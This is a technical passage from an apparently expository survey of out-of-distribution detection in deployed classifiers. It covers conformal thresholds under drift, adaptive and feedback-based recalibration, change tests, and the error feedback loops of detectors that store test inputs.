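$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \frac{t-1}{N-1}\,(1-\alpha_{\min}).$$

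With five tasks and a minimum of 0.5, the widths are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. For each new input, the system picks the width of the task the input most resembles. It also multiplies the softmax confidence by a measure of that resemblance, so an input has to match both a class and a task to count as ID.

On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the share of outliers missed fell from 63.5% to 55.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.4% to 78.0%. Making all the bells narrow reduced the misses only to 60.1% and lowered accuracy by more than two points. The gains were smaller on ImageNet-R, where the same object may appear as a cartoon, a sketch or origami. With 40 tasks, misses fell from 44.8% to 44.0%. Udayangani and colleagues explain that narrow bells also make the classifier less tolerant of legitimate variation within a class.

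The formula for the widths depends on $N$, the total number of tasks. A benchmark fixes that number in advance, but the developer of a food classifier that keeps learning new dishes would have to guess it.

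## Resetting the threshold after deployment

If winter light has raised the score of every upload, the developer needs a new threshold. The easiest way to set one is to collect a thousand recent photographs that definitely show food and use them as the new calibration set. The false-alarm guarantee then holds again for later uploads like them. A developer who can't get such photographs might have to rely on knowledge of how the inputs have changed, verdicts on the detector's past decisions, or the unlabelled uploads alone. The guarantee depends on which of these is available.

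### Reweighting the old calibration set

Suppose the calibration set has 900 daylight photographs and 100 candlelit ones, but by winter half of all food photographs are candlelit. The old set still contains both kinds, only in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with weights. An input's weight is its probability density among new ID inputs divided by its density among old ones:

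$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Daylight photographs have gone from 90% of the total to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each candlelit photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Tibshirani and colleagues used the weights to build prediction sets. *ConfHit* (2026) writes out the matching p-value for outlier detection. With higher scores meaning more OOD, the reverse of the paper's convention, it is

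$$u_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s(X_i) \ge s(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)}.$$

Suppose 18 daylight and 12 candlelit calibration photographs score at least as high as a new candlelit upload. The ordinary p-value is 31/1,001, or 3.1%, so a detector with a 5% target raises an alarm. The weighted p-value is (5 + 10 + 60)/(5 + 500 + 500), or 7.5%, so the weighted detector accepts the upload.

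The proof adapts the ranking argument. If we see all $n+1$ photographs without knowing which one is new, the probability that a given photograph is the new one is proportional to its weight. These probabilities are all equal if the shift left the old and new densities equal. The weighted p-value adds up the probabilities for every photograph that scores at least as high as the upload, so an ID upload has at most an $\alpha$ chance of a p-value of $\alpha$ or less.

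Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They built intervals meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, then resampled the test data to create a shift. Ordinary intervals contained the answer only 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. Tibshirani and colleagues knew the exact weights because they had created the shift.

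The weighted results also varied more from one random split of the data to another. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which is about 360 for the 1,000 food photographs. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) obtains a guarantee for one particular set by running the weighted method at a stricter level.

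Weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no candlelit photographs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* therefore requires that anything the new ID distribution can produce also had some chance of appearing under the old one. A few examples with very large weights can also make the threshold unstable.

Developers rarely know the density ratio, so they usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. This is risky for OOD detection because the recent inputs include outliers. Selfies appear only among the recent uploads, so the classifier may give them very large weights. An input's own weight is part of the numerator of its p-value, so every input has its own smallest attainable p-value, as *Beyond Validity* (2026) notes. In the example, an upload with a weight above about 53 could never get a p-value below 5%, however high it scored.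 If selfies had weights that large, the detector would accept them because they are new.

Weighting also complicates decisions about many inputs at once. The usual procedure for limiting the share of alarms that are false relies on a form of positive dependence between p-values, which weighting can remove. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) provides a replacement that still guarantees the limit if the weights are correct.

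### Adjusting after each mistake

A developer who learns which alarms were false can do without the density ratio. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level of the test after every input. They also worked with prediction sets, where a mistake is a set that leaves out the right answer. For a detector, let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the $t$-th ID input raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. The detector flags inputs with a p-value of at most $\alpha_t$, and the level changes by

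$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With a 5% target and the ID scores of the running example, three steps might go as follows:

| Food photograph | Level before | Score threshold | Result | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | 1.645 | False alarm | 4.525% |
| 2 | 4.525% | 1.693 | Accepted | 4.550% |
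| 3 | 4.550% | 1.690 | Accepted | 4.575% |

A false alarm lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points, and each accepted photograph raises it by 0.025. Nineteen accepted photographs therefore offset one false alarm, so the level stays steady when one photograph in 20 causes a false alarm.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After $T$ inputs, the level has moved by $\gamma$ times the difference between the target number of false alarms, $\alpha T$, and the actual number. The level can't wander far, because a detector with a level below zero flags nothing, which pushes the level back up, and one with a level above 1 flags everything, which pushes it down. Hence

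$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the data may drift, change suddenly or come from an adversary. With the settings in the table, the bound is 191/$T$. After 10,000 food photographs, the average false-alarm rate must be between 3.1% and 6.9%. After 1,000, it could still be as high as 24%.

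An average false-alarm rate of 5% is a weaker guarantee than a 5% rate at each moment. If traffic is the same every day, a detector with no false alarms from Monday to Friday and a rate of 17.5% at weekends also averages 5%. Gibbs and Candès show that the method keeps the rate approximately right at most times when the shift is small and the predictor takes a simple form. With a larger step size, the method follows changes faster, but the level is less steady.

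They tested the method on stock-market volatility, where the true value is known the next day. They plotted four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With a fixed level, coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to its 90% target. The adaptive version also performed well on the other eight stocks.

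The developer does not automatically learn the next day whether an upload was food. Reviewers can check the uploads that raised alarms, but the rule also requires knowing which accepted uploads were in-distribution (ID). If selfies are rare, the developer can treat every accepted upload as food with little harm, because each missed selfie raises the level by only 0.025 points.

A steady error rate can hide a serious change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) includes a test in which a language model answers ten-option questions and the method keeps a set of plausible answers. When the questions became concentrated on philosophy, a fixed threshold left out the right answer 48.6% of the time, up from 12.6%. An adaptive threshold with a 10% target left it out only 10.7% of the time, but it did so by keeping an average of 8.9 of the ten options. A developer watching the adaptive threshold's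 error rate would have seen almost no change, although a separate monitor raised an alarm.

### Learning from human reviewers

The methods so far control false alarms and leave missed outliers uncontrolled. In medical diagnosis, missing a case can be far worse than ordering an unnecessary check. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore use labels to limit the share of outliers the detector accepts. (They call this share the false positive rate and give ID inputs the higher scores.)

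In this system, a person labels every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones (20% in the experiments). Suppose the reviewers find 90 selfies among the flagged uploads and 2 in the sample of accepted ones. Since the sample covers about a fifth of the accepted uploads, the detector has missed an estimated 10 selfies out of about 100. The system then chooses the threshold that flags the fewest ID inputs while keeping the estimated miss rate, plus a margin for sampling error, at or below the target.

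The method also retrains the score once enough new outliers have accumulated, by training a small network on the classifier's features to separate those outliers from stored ID examples. The margin has to allow for this retraining, because the choice of which inputs to label depended on earlier scores and thresholds. Yamada and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer chooses, the miss rate stays within the target at all times after an initial period. The proof covers every threshold and every version of the score simultaneously.

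Unlike adaptive conformal inference, this method has a guarantee that holds at each moment, but only while the ID and OOD distributions stay fixed. The experiments also used a less cautious margin than the one in the proof.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the system kept misses below the 5% target in every test with unchanging outliers. At first it flagged everything, because it had seen too few outliers to justify any threshold. When it started from the energy score, retraining eventually raised the share of ID images accepted by more than 40% over the best result from adjusting the threshold alone.

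In other tests, the outliers changed halfway through a run. The miss rate exceeded the target when the new outliers looked more like the ID images than the old ones had, and stayed below it when they looked less like them. The retrained score initially produced larger violations than a fixed score because it was closely fitted to the old outliers, but it recovered quickly. Using only the most recent outliers sped up the recovery but widened the margin, because there were fewer labels.

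Feedback can also limit the share of alarms that are false. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) adjust the threshold using feedback on whether past decisions were correct, which may arrive immediately or after a delay. They prove guarantees on the share of false alarms, including a version for conformal p-values.

### Testing whether the data have changed

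A developer may prefer to leave the threshold alone until there is evidence that it no longer fits. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the main kind of test to work by Vovk and others in 2003. It works like a bet against exchangeability. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each input by an amount that depends on the p-value $u$. One common choice is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{u}}.$$

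A p-value of 1% multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 100% halves it. Three p-values of 1% in a row would raise a stake of 1 to 125. If p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A sequence of fair bets like this is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a starting stake of 1 ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs.

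The bound requires independent p-values, which the test produces if it ranks each input against all earlier ones and breaks ties at random. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* acknowledges that the bound doesn't strictly apply to p-values from a single fixed calibration set.

These tests can be slow to detect a change that follows a long stable period. While the data are stable, the logarithm of the stake falls by an average of 0.19 per input, so after 100 inputs a typical stake has shrunk from 1 to about four billionths. Reaching 100 would then take 15 p-values of 1%, instead of three. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing tests of this type can have long delays and proposes a better version. Another remedy is to restart the bet at intervals and combine the results.

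Betting on the p-values cannot detect some changes. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the p-values uniform, even when the score is based on full knowledge of the original distribution. Uniform p-values fall below 5% exactly 5% of the time, so a detector with that threshold still flags 5% of the new inputs. If those inputs are all legitimate, the false-alarm rate is unchanged, but if they are outliers, the detector misses 95% of them.

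A successful bet also doesn't identify the cause. Winter light and many selfies can both produce a run of small p-values, but the developer should raise the threshold for winter light and keep it for selfies. *WATCH* (2025) bases its bets on weighted p-values. If the weights correctly describe an expected shift, the bets stay fair, so a growing stake points to a change that the weights don't cover. The model must also stay fixed during the test.

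### Resetting the threshold without labels

Adjusting the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of *all* uploads needs no labels and handles winter light well, but it can lower the detection rate when selfies become more common. If selfies rise from 1% of uploads to 10% in the running example, the threshold has to rise from about 1.74 to 3.03 to keep the overall alarm rate at 5%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 49%.

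Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out exactly how much evidence such a detector gives of a lasting change. The threshold $q_t$ moves by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if input $t$ raises an alarm, whatever its true label. If every score suddenly rises by $\delta$, the threshold eventually rises by about $\delta$ too. Since each extra alarm moves it by $\eta$, the change produces about $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. With a step size of 0.05, a rise of 1 produces 20.

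Slow changes are even harder to see in the alarm rate. If scores rise by $c$ per input, the alarm rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$, as long as this is below 100%. In a simulation with a 10% target, a sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed the alarm rate to 26% before it returned to normal, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

Balachandran proposes a method that allows for outliers when resetting the threshold. Measurements across 96 combinations of dataset and encoder, covering images, text and documents, motivated the proposal. Thresholds set on training examples with a 10% target gave an average false-alarm rate of 19.4%, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out ID test examples.

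Balachandran compares training and test data from the same benchmarks, with no time passing between the two sets, but calls the difference drift and the threshold stale. In the detector's rescaled features, the test examples had a different spread from the training examples, and recentring them made no difference. The rescaling was fitted only to training examples, so this may be another case of the broken symmetry that arises when a developer calibrates on training data. If so, holding back some ID examples would remove much of the problem. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how fast a properly set threshold goes out of date.

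The proposed correction would also apply to real drift. Suppose the target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is 10%, and 5% of the latest 10,000 uploads are OOD. The other 9,500 show food, so up to 950 false alarms are acceptable. The developer can therefore set the threshold to flag the 950 highest-scoring uploads. Even if all of them showed food, the false-alarm rate would be 10%. In general, the detector may flag a share $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)$ of the stream, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate.

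To estimate $\varepsilon$, the method computes a p-value for each recent input using the old training scores. If ID p-values are uniform and outliers all have small ones, then only ID inputs have p-values above one half, and half of them do. The estimate from $n$ inputs is

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : u(x_i) > 1/2\}}{n/2}.$$

If 4,750 of 10,000 uploads have p-values above one half, the estimate is 5%. The method adds a margin for sampling error to this estimate and another to the threshold.

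The guarantee requires that the final estimate not be too low. Outliers with p-values above one half lower the estimate because the method counts them as ID, while drift that raises ID scores increases it by making ID p-values smaller. The guarantee therefore assumes that the upward error is at least as large as the downward one. For example, if 100 of the 500 outliers have p-values above one half, drift must have moved at least 100 food photographs below one half. Nobody can check this without labels. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can use a fixed upper limit instead, such as "at most 10% of uploads are OOD".

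When outliers are rare, the false-alarm rate depends little on how common the developer assumes they are. Suppose 5% of 10,000 uploads are OOD, but the developer assumes none are and sets the threshold to flag 1,000. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1,000/9,500, or 10.5%, compared with the 10% the developer expects. Setting the threshold on recent inputs provides most of the protection against excess false alarms.

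Balachandran tested the correction in 1,695 runs where no more than 10% of inputs were OOD and the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. With the correction, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The median detection rate was about 67% of what an ideally set threshold would achieve, and 63% in a repeat with new random seeds. Bursts of outliers violate an assumption of the proof, but they did not raise the false-alarm rate.

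The low false-alarm rate reflects how much detection the method gives up. Real outliers count toward the quota, so if all 500 selfies are among the 950 flagged uploads, only 450 of the alarms are false. At 10% contamination, the quota is 900 uploads but there are 1,000 outliers, so the detector must miss at least 100 of them. The margin on the threshold reduces the quota further. In the tests, the method achieved a median of 81% of the ideal detection rate at 1% contamination, 75% at 5% and 54% at 10%.

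### Two worlds with the same uploads

Some loss of detection is unavoidable. Balachandran proves this with two scenarios in which the unlabelled scores are identical. In both, the developer starts with a threshold that 10% of food photographs used to score above.

In the drift world, every upload is still food, but more of the photographs now get high scores. In the contaminated world, food scores haven't changed, but 5% of uploads are outliers. The outliers' scores follow the same distribution as the top 10% of food scores. For 10,000 uploads, the expected numbers are:

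| | Drift world | Contaminated world |
|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Food above the old threshold | 1,450 | 950 |
| Outliers, all above the old threshold | 0 | 500 |
| All uploads above the old threshold | 1,450 | 1,450 |

The drifted food scores can be given exactly the distribution of the mixed scores in the contaminated world. This is a genuine upward drift, since no score level has become less likely to be exceeded. The ceiling then follows in four steps:

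1. The old calibration scores and the new unlabelled scores are the same in both worlds. Any method that uses only these must therefore choose its threshold in the same way in both.
2. In the drift world, every alarm is false. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10%, the detector can flag at most 1,000 of the 10,000 uploads, so it has to raise the threshold.
3. In the contaminated world, the same threshold also flags at most 1,000 of the 1,450 uploads above the old threshold, or 69%.
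4. Above the old threshold, food and outliers have the same distribution of scores. The detector therefore flags the same share of each, so it catches at most 69% of the outliers.

With target $\alpha$ and contamination rate $\varepsilon$, the share of uploads above the old threshold is $\varepsilon + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)$. The detector can flag at most a share $\alpha$, so its detection rate in the contaminated world is at most

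$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At a 10% target, this is 92% for 1% contamination, 69% for 5% and 53% for 10%. Someone who knew they were in the contaminated world could keep the old threshold and catch every outlier, with the intended 10% false-alarm rate.

The ceiling applies to outliers that score exactly like the highest-scoring food. Other outliers may be easier to detect, which is how the correction could reach 75% of the ideal detection rate at 5% contamination. Balachandran warns that the overall median of 67%, though close to the ceiling of 69%, doesn't show that the method is almost as good as possible, because the outliers in the tests were much easier to detect than the worst case.

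Atarmla uses a similar argument for gradual change. Suppose a monitor must tolerate legitimate drift of up to 0.001 per input in either direction. If legitimate drift lowers scores by 0.001 per input and a fault raises them by 0.002, the scores rise by 0.001 per input, as they could under tolerated drift with no fault. The probability that the monitor raises an alarm therefore can't exceed its permitted false-alarm probability. After 2,000 inputs the fault has added 4 to each score, and it remains just as hard to detect. This limit also applies to the betting tests if they must tolerate the same drift. It is a worst case, because the legitimate drift must move in the opposite direction to the fault to hide it.

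### What can tell the two worlds apart

More unlabelled scores would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds. Density ratios estimated from the scores would not help either, because in the example the estimated ratio would be 0.95 below the old threshold and 1.45 above it in both worlds. A developer who treats this ratio as a change in food scores is assuming the drift world. The ratio helps only if the developer has learned from another source how food photographs have changed.

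The contamination rate is zero in one world and 5% in the other, so knowing the exact rate would settle the question. Knowing only that the rate is at most 5% would not, because both worlds meet that limit.

Another option is to assume that ID data haven't changed. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, do this for a buyer of data, such as a hospital that wants more X-rays like its own. They test whether the contamination in a seller's data exceeds a chosen limit. Their method assumes that the seller's ID examples are exchangeable with the buyer's, which rules out drift. This assumption fails if the seller's X-ray machine makes legitimate images look different. They also assume that the outlier distribution doesn't contain a share of the ID distribution, so that the contamination rate is well defined.

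Labels require no such assumption, and a few can be enough to tell these two worlds apart. In the contaminated world, about 34% of the uploads above the old threshold are outliers. If a reviewer checks ten of them at random, the chance that all ten are food is only about 1.5%, whereas in the drift world all ten would be food. Controlling an error rate precisely takes many more labels, as the early stages of Yamada and colleagues' experiments showed. The labels also have to come from outside the detector, because labels based on its own scores would be the same in both worlds.

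## Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Resetting the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help when a selfie scores lower than a badly lit curry. Some detectors therefore use recent inputs to change the score itself. They keep the classifier fixed, store inputs that look clearly ID or clearly OOD, and compare later inputs with the stored ones.

The memory can supply information that the ID data lack. Suppose again that outlier scores average either 3 or −3. The training data don't show which, but the first few outliers do. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites the proof by Fang and colleagues as a reason to learn from inputs the detector receives in use.

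The AdaODD method starts with a memory of training features and scores each input by its average distance to the nearest entries. An input joins the memory as OOD if its score is well above the threshold, and as ID if its score is well below. Once a selfie is stored as an outlier, however, the next selfie will be close to it and so look normal. In the paper's example, the threshold is 1 and an outlier is 1.41 away from the nearest ID entry. With a similar outlier in the memory, the nearest distance falls to 0.71 and the detector would accept the input. AdaODD therefore multiplies distances to stored outliers by a constant above 1. In this example, a constant of 2 would bring the score back to 1.41.

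Two later methods divide the memory by class. *PROTON* (2026), which uses a frozen medical image-text model, keeps a short queue of recent images for each class and adds to it only after a confidence check. *DCAC* keeps a separate store of uncertain inputs for each class, because outliers that get the same wrong label tend to look alike.

### A dictionary of outliers

*OODD* uses two dictionaries of feature vectors. The ID dictionary comes from training images and never changes. The OOD dictionary has a fixed number of places (512 in the CIFAR-100 tests) and holds the inputs least similar to the ID dictionary. When it is full, a new input gets in only if it looks less ID than the most ID-looking entry, which it replaces. With higher scores meaning more OOD, the score is

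$$s_{\text{OODD}}(x) = \cos\bigl(h(x), o_{(5)}\bigr) - \cos\bigl(h(x), d_{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $o_{(5)}$ is the fifth most similar entry in the OOD dictionary and $d_{(k)}$ the $k$-th most similar in the ID dictionary. For the food classifier, the similarities might be as follows:

| Upload | Similarity to food | Similarity to stored outliers | Score from food alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
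| Ordinary pizza | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Badly lit curry | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Selfie | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The curry and the selfie tie if the detector compares them only with food. The stored selfies break the tie.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and both detectors accepting 95% of ID images, OODD missed 24.7% of outliers that look quite different from the ID data, compared with 53.7% for nearest-neighbour distance. The improvement was smaller on outliers that resemble the ID data, where the share missed fell from 61.2% to 57.0%.

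OODD also helped when the kind of outlier changed during the test. The researchers presented textures, scenes from Places365 and house numbers one after another, in three different orders. The table gives the share of outliers missed:

| Order | Textures | Scenes | House numbers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without OODD | 53.6% | 60.7% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Textures, scenes, house numbers | 35.3% | 53.6% | 18.7% | 35.9% |
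| Scenes, house numbers, textures | 45.4% | 50.6% | 17.8% | 37.9% |
| House numbers, textures, scenes | 42.4% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

Each kind of outlier was easiest to detect when it came first. *DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to OODD's replacement rule, which rarely displaces the most extreme early outliers and so leaves little room for new kinds. *DynProto* replaces the oldest entry instead, and in the paper's own tests this gave a higher AUROC for every order of outliers tried. However, the detector then discards outliers that may return.

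### How one mistake leads to another

Suppose the OOD dictionary has stored five badly lit photos of curry by mistake. The next badly lit curry photo might have a similarity of 0.9 to them, which gives it a score of 0.3, the same as a selfie. If the detector also uses this score to decide what to store, it is likely to store the new photo too, which raises the scores of more curry photos.

Balachandran works out where this process ends. Let $\rho$ be the share of the OOD dictionary that consists of ID inputs, which are the wrong entries. Suppose the expected share of wrong entries among newly stored inputs is

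$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho.$$

Here $a$ is the error rate with a clean dictionary, and $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. If the detector stores $m$ inputs from a batch and the dictionary then has $n$ entries, the expected new share is

$$\rho + \frac{m}{n}\bigl(a + b\rho - \rho\bigr).$$

The share rises as long as new entries are wrong more often than old ones, and it stops changing when $\rho = a + b\rho$. For $b$ below 1, the equilibrium is therefore

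$$\rho^* = \min\left(1,\; \frac{a}{1-b}\right).$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.5$, the equilibrium is 0.02/0.5, so 4% of the dictionary is wrong. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.95$, it is 0.05/0.05, so the whole dictionary is wrong. The second initial error rate is only 2.5 times the first, but the loop multiplies it by 20 instead of 2. If $b$ is 1 or more, any initial error rate above zero eventually fills the dictionary with wrong entries. Balachandran proves that the actual share of wrong entries, which fluctuates randomly from batch to batch, also converges to the equilibrium under fairly mild conditions.

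### Rare outliers and full dictionaries

Balachandran tested these dynamics on the 96 combinations of dataset and encoder described in the previous section. Outliers made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of each stream and arrived either at random or in bursts. One detector stored the inputs from each batch that looked most OOD in a dictionary. The baseline was a detector that used the same features but never updated.

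When outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, over 90% of the dictionary entries were wrong, and the AUROC was on average 0.163 below that of the frozen detector. With outliers at 1%, detection got worse in all 96 settings, by as much as 0.41. A replication with new random seeds found an average loss of 0.114. At its fixed threshold, the damaged detector flagged almost nothing, so the number of alarms would not have revealed the problem.

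Rare outliers cause errors because the detector stores a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contains no outliers. Suppose it stores the six highest-scoring uploads out of every 64. If 10% of uploads are selfies and they arrive at random, a typical batch has about six, so most of the dictionary's entries could be selfies. But if the selfies fill one batch in ten and the other nine contain only food, 54 of every 60 stored uploads are food. If only 1% of uploads are selfies, a batch has fewer than one on average, so at least 89% of the entries must be food however good the score is.

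The values of $a$ and $b$ that Balachandran measured at each contamination rate support this explanation. The last column applies the equilibrium formula to them:

| Outliers in the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Wrong entries at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1%, the fixed quota causes nearly all the wrong entries, and the loop adds almost none. At 10%, 17% of the admitted entries would be wrong with a clean dictionary, and the loop raises that to 74%.

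Balachandran also fitted one line to all the contamination rates together, but its slope of 0.947 is not reliable evidence of a very strong loop. Once a dictionary has settled, the share of wrong entries among new arrivals equals the share already there, whatever the cause. Combining streams that settled at different levels would give a slope close to 1 even if the dictionary had no influence on what entered it. Balachandran likewise attributes the slope to the storage rule, not the encoders. If the figures in the table combine many datasets, they may also overstate the loop, though by less. The measured losses in AUROC don't depend on these fits.

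Storing fewer inputs reduced the harm but did not remove it. In a smaller test with 12 settings, the average loss was 0.367 when the detector stored half of each batch and 0.082 when it stored 5%. A detector that stored the most ID-looking inputs in an ID memory, as AdaODD does, lost only 0.026 in the main experiment. This fits the explanation, because the most ID-looking inputs are almost always ID when outliers are rare.

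Balachandran's average losses don't measure OODD's performance, because the tested dictionary differs from the published method in one important way. OODD compares a new input only with its fixed ID dictionary when deciding whether to store it, so wrong entries can't help similar inputs get in. But the dictionary that stores new inputs still has a fixed number of places to fill. If a stream has only 100 outliers, a full dictionary of 512 entries must contain at least 412 that aren't outliers. According to the OODD paper, detection declines when this dictionary is too large, because it accumulates ID data.

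Other methods also do worse when outliers are rare, though to different degrees. Wu and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet pictures per outlier and compared their detector with a static one, NegLabel. The table gives the share of outliers missed:

| ID images per outlier | Static detector | Wu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 44.1% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 43.8% | 29.2% |
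| 500 | 44.4% | 67.0% |

After a start-up period, the detector splits the scores in each batch into two groups and stores the group that looks more OOD. With 500 ID images per outlier, a batch of 512 contains about one outlier, so the stored group can consist mostly of ID images. Adding images of random noise to the stream provided some obvious outliers for the split and reduced the misses from 67% to 39%, only slightly below the static detector's 44%.

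*TINS* (2026) found a milder decline with another method that learns from test inputs. The method missed 2.5% of outliers when they were as common as ID images and 12.2% when there were 50 ID images for every outlier, but it beat the static detector at every ratio tested. These results suggest that a memory can help at 2% contamination and hurt at 0.2%, and that the level at which it starts to hurt depends on the method and on how the outliers arrive.

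### Checking against something that doesn't change

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, describe another way for mistakes to sustain themselves. Their detector, DART, keeps a running average of the features that look ID and another of those that look OOD, and scores each input by its relative distance to the two. Updating the ID side has a clear benefit when familiar objects change in appearance. On heavily distorted ImageNet pictures and outliers, DART had an AUROC of 89%, while OODD, with its fixed ID dictionary, fell from 87% on undistorted images to 74%. (On distorted CIFAR-100 images, OODD had the higher AUROC.)

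But if early guesses are bad enough, the two averages can end up reversed, and later updates then keep them that way. DART therefore periodically compares them with the average of the images that the softmax score rates as ID, and swaps them if they appear reversed. The softmax score comes from the frozen classifier, so reversed averages can't affect it. It can still be wrong for other reasons, such as heavy distortion, so the check can fail.

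Balachandran's repair, called WARDEN, uses a frozen reference for every decision about what to store. The reference is a set of ID examples collected before deployment, and the score used for admission is also frozen. Each input gets a conformal p-value $p$ from its rank among the reference examples, which the method converts to a measure of evidence:

$$e = 0.1\, p^{-0.9}.$$

This is a steeper version of the bet used to test for a change in the data, and its average for ID inputs is again at most about 1. From a batch of 64, the gate admits the $k$ inputs with the most evidence, for the largest $k$ at which all of them have

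$$e \ge \frac{64}{0.1\,k}.$$

Even if all 64 entered, each would need $e \ge 10$, which means a p-value of at most about 0.6%. The condition is stricter in practice. With the 1,500 reference examples used in the experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an $e$ of about 72. So $k$ must be at least 9, and a single selfie can never enter, however unusual it is. Batches with no convincing group of outliers add nothing to the dictionary, so there is no longer a fixed quota.

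The gate also stops the feedback loop. In a batch of 64 food photographs, on average at most about 0.4 have a p-value below 0.6%. Allowing for an unlucky reference set, Balachandran puts the limit at 0.62 wrong entries per batch, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on the dictionary, so existing wrong entries don't make new ones more likely. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. A few replication runs exceeded this, but their dictionaries had fewer than ten entries.

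Requiring strong evidence for each entry, and keeping that evidence independent of the dictionary, protects the dictionary from wrong admissions. Limiting the average share of wrong admissions in each batch would not be enough on its own. Suppose a gate wrongly admits one food photograph from one batch in ten and nothing from the other nine. The share of wrong admissions is 100% in one batch and zero in the rest, so it averages 10%, but every entry in the dictionary is wrong.

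### An adversary who chooses the outliers

The same limit holds even if an attacker who knows the entire reference set and the code chooses the number, position and features of all the outliers. Wrong entries are by definition ID inputs, which the attacker doesn't control. The proof requires only that the ID inputs remain exchangeable with the reference examples.

The attacker can still evade detection, which Balachandran simulated by moving each outlier's features towards the nearest reference example. Moving them a quarter of the way cut the gated detector's detection rate from 61.5% to 21.6%, and moving them halfway cut it to 4.1%. The false-alarm rate didn't rise, and the detector added no wrong entries to its dictionary. Without the gate, over 90% of the dictionary's entries were wrong at every attack strength.

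The simulation altered features directly and did not search for the most damaging attack on the original images or text. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can tamper with the reference set or with other users' legitimate uploads. For example, an attacker who added selfies to the reference set before deployment would make later selfies look ordinary to the detector.

### Safety without better detection

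The gate made the dictionary safe but not useful. WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen score, so it has the same AUROC as the frozen detector. To raise alarms, it splits a 10% false-alarm allowance equally between the frozen score and a second test based on similarity to the dictionary. Balachandran compared this with two simpler rules that use only the frozen score.

With a 5% false-alarm allowance, the frozen score alone had an average detection rate of 62.3%, and adding the dictionary test raised it only to 62.6%. Giving the frozen score the whole 10% allowance produced a detection rate higher than WARDEN's by a median of 11 points, but also more false alarms, averaging 9.9% compared with WARDEN's 5.7%. A developer who can tolerate those false alarms would therefore do better without the dictionary.

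Balachandran found no benefit from an accurate memory either. Adding thousands of correctly identified ID examples to an ID memory changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, and scores based on an OOD dictionary did worse than the frozen score even when the dictionary was clean. These results are hard to reconcile with OODD's gains on CIFAR-100. The features, which Balachandran rescaled to vary equally in every direction, may explain part of the difference. The scoring rules also differed. Testing the published OODD rule on the same bursty streams would help settle the question.

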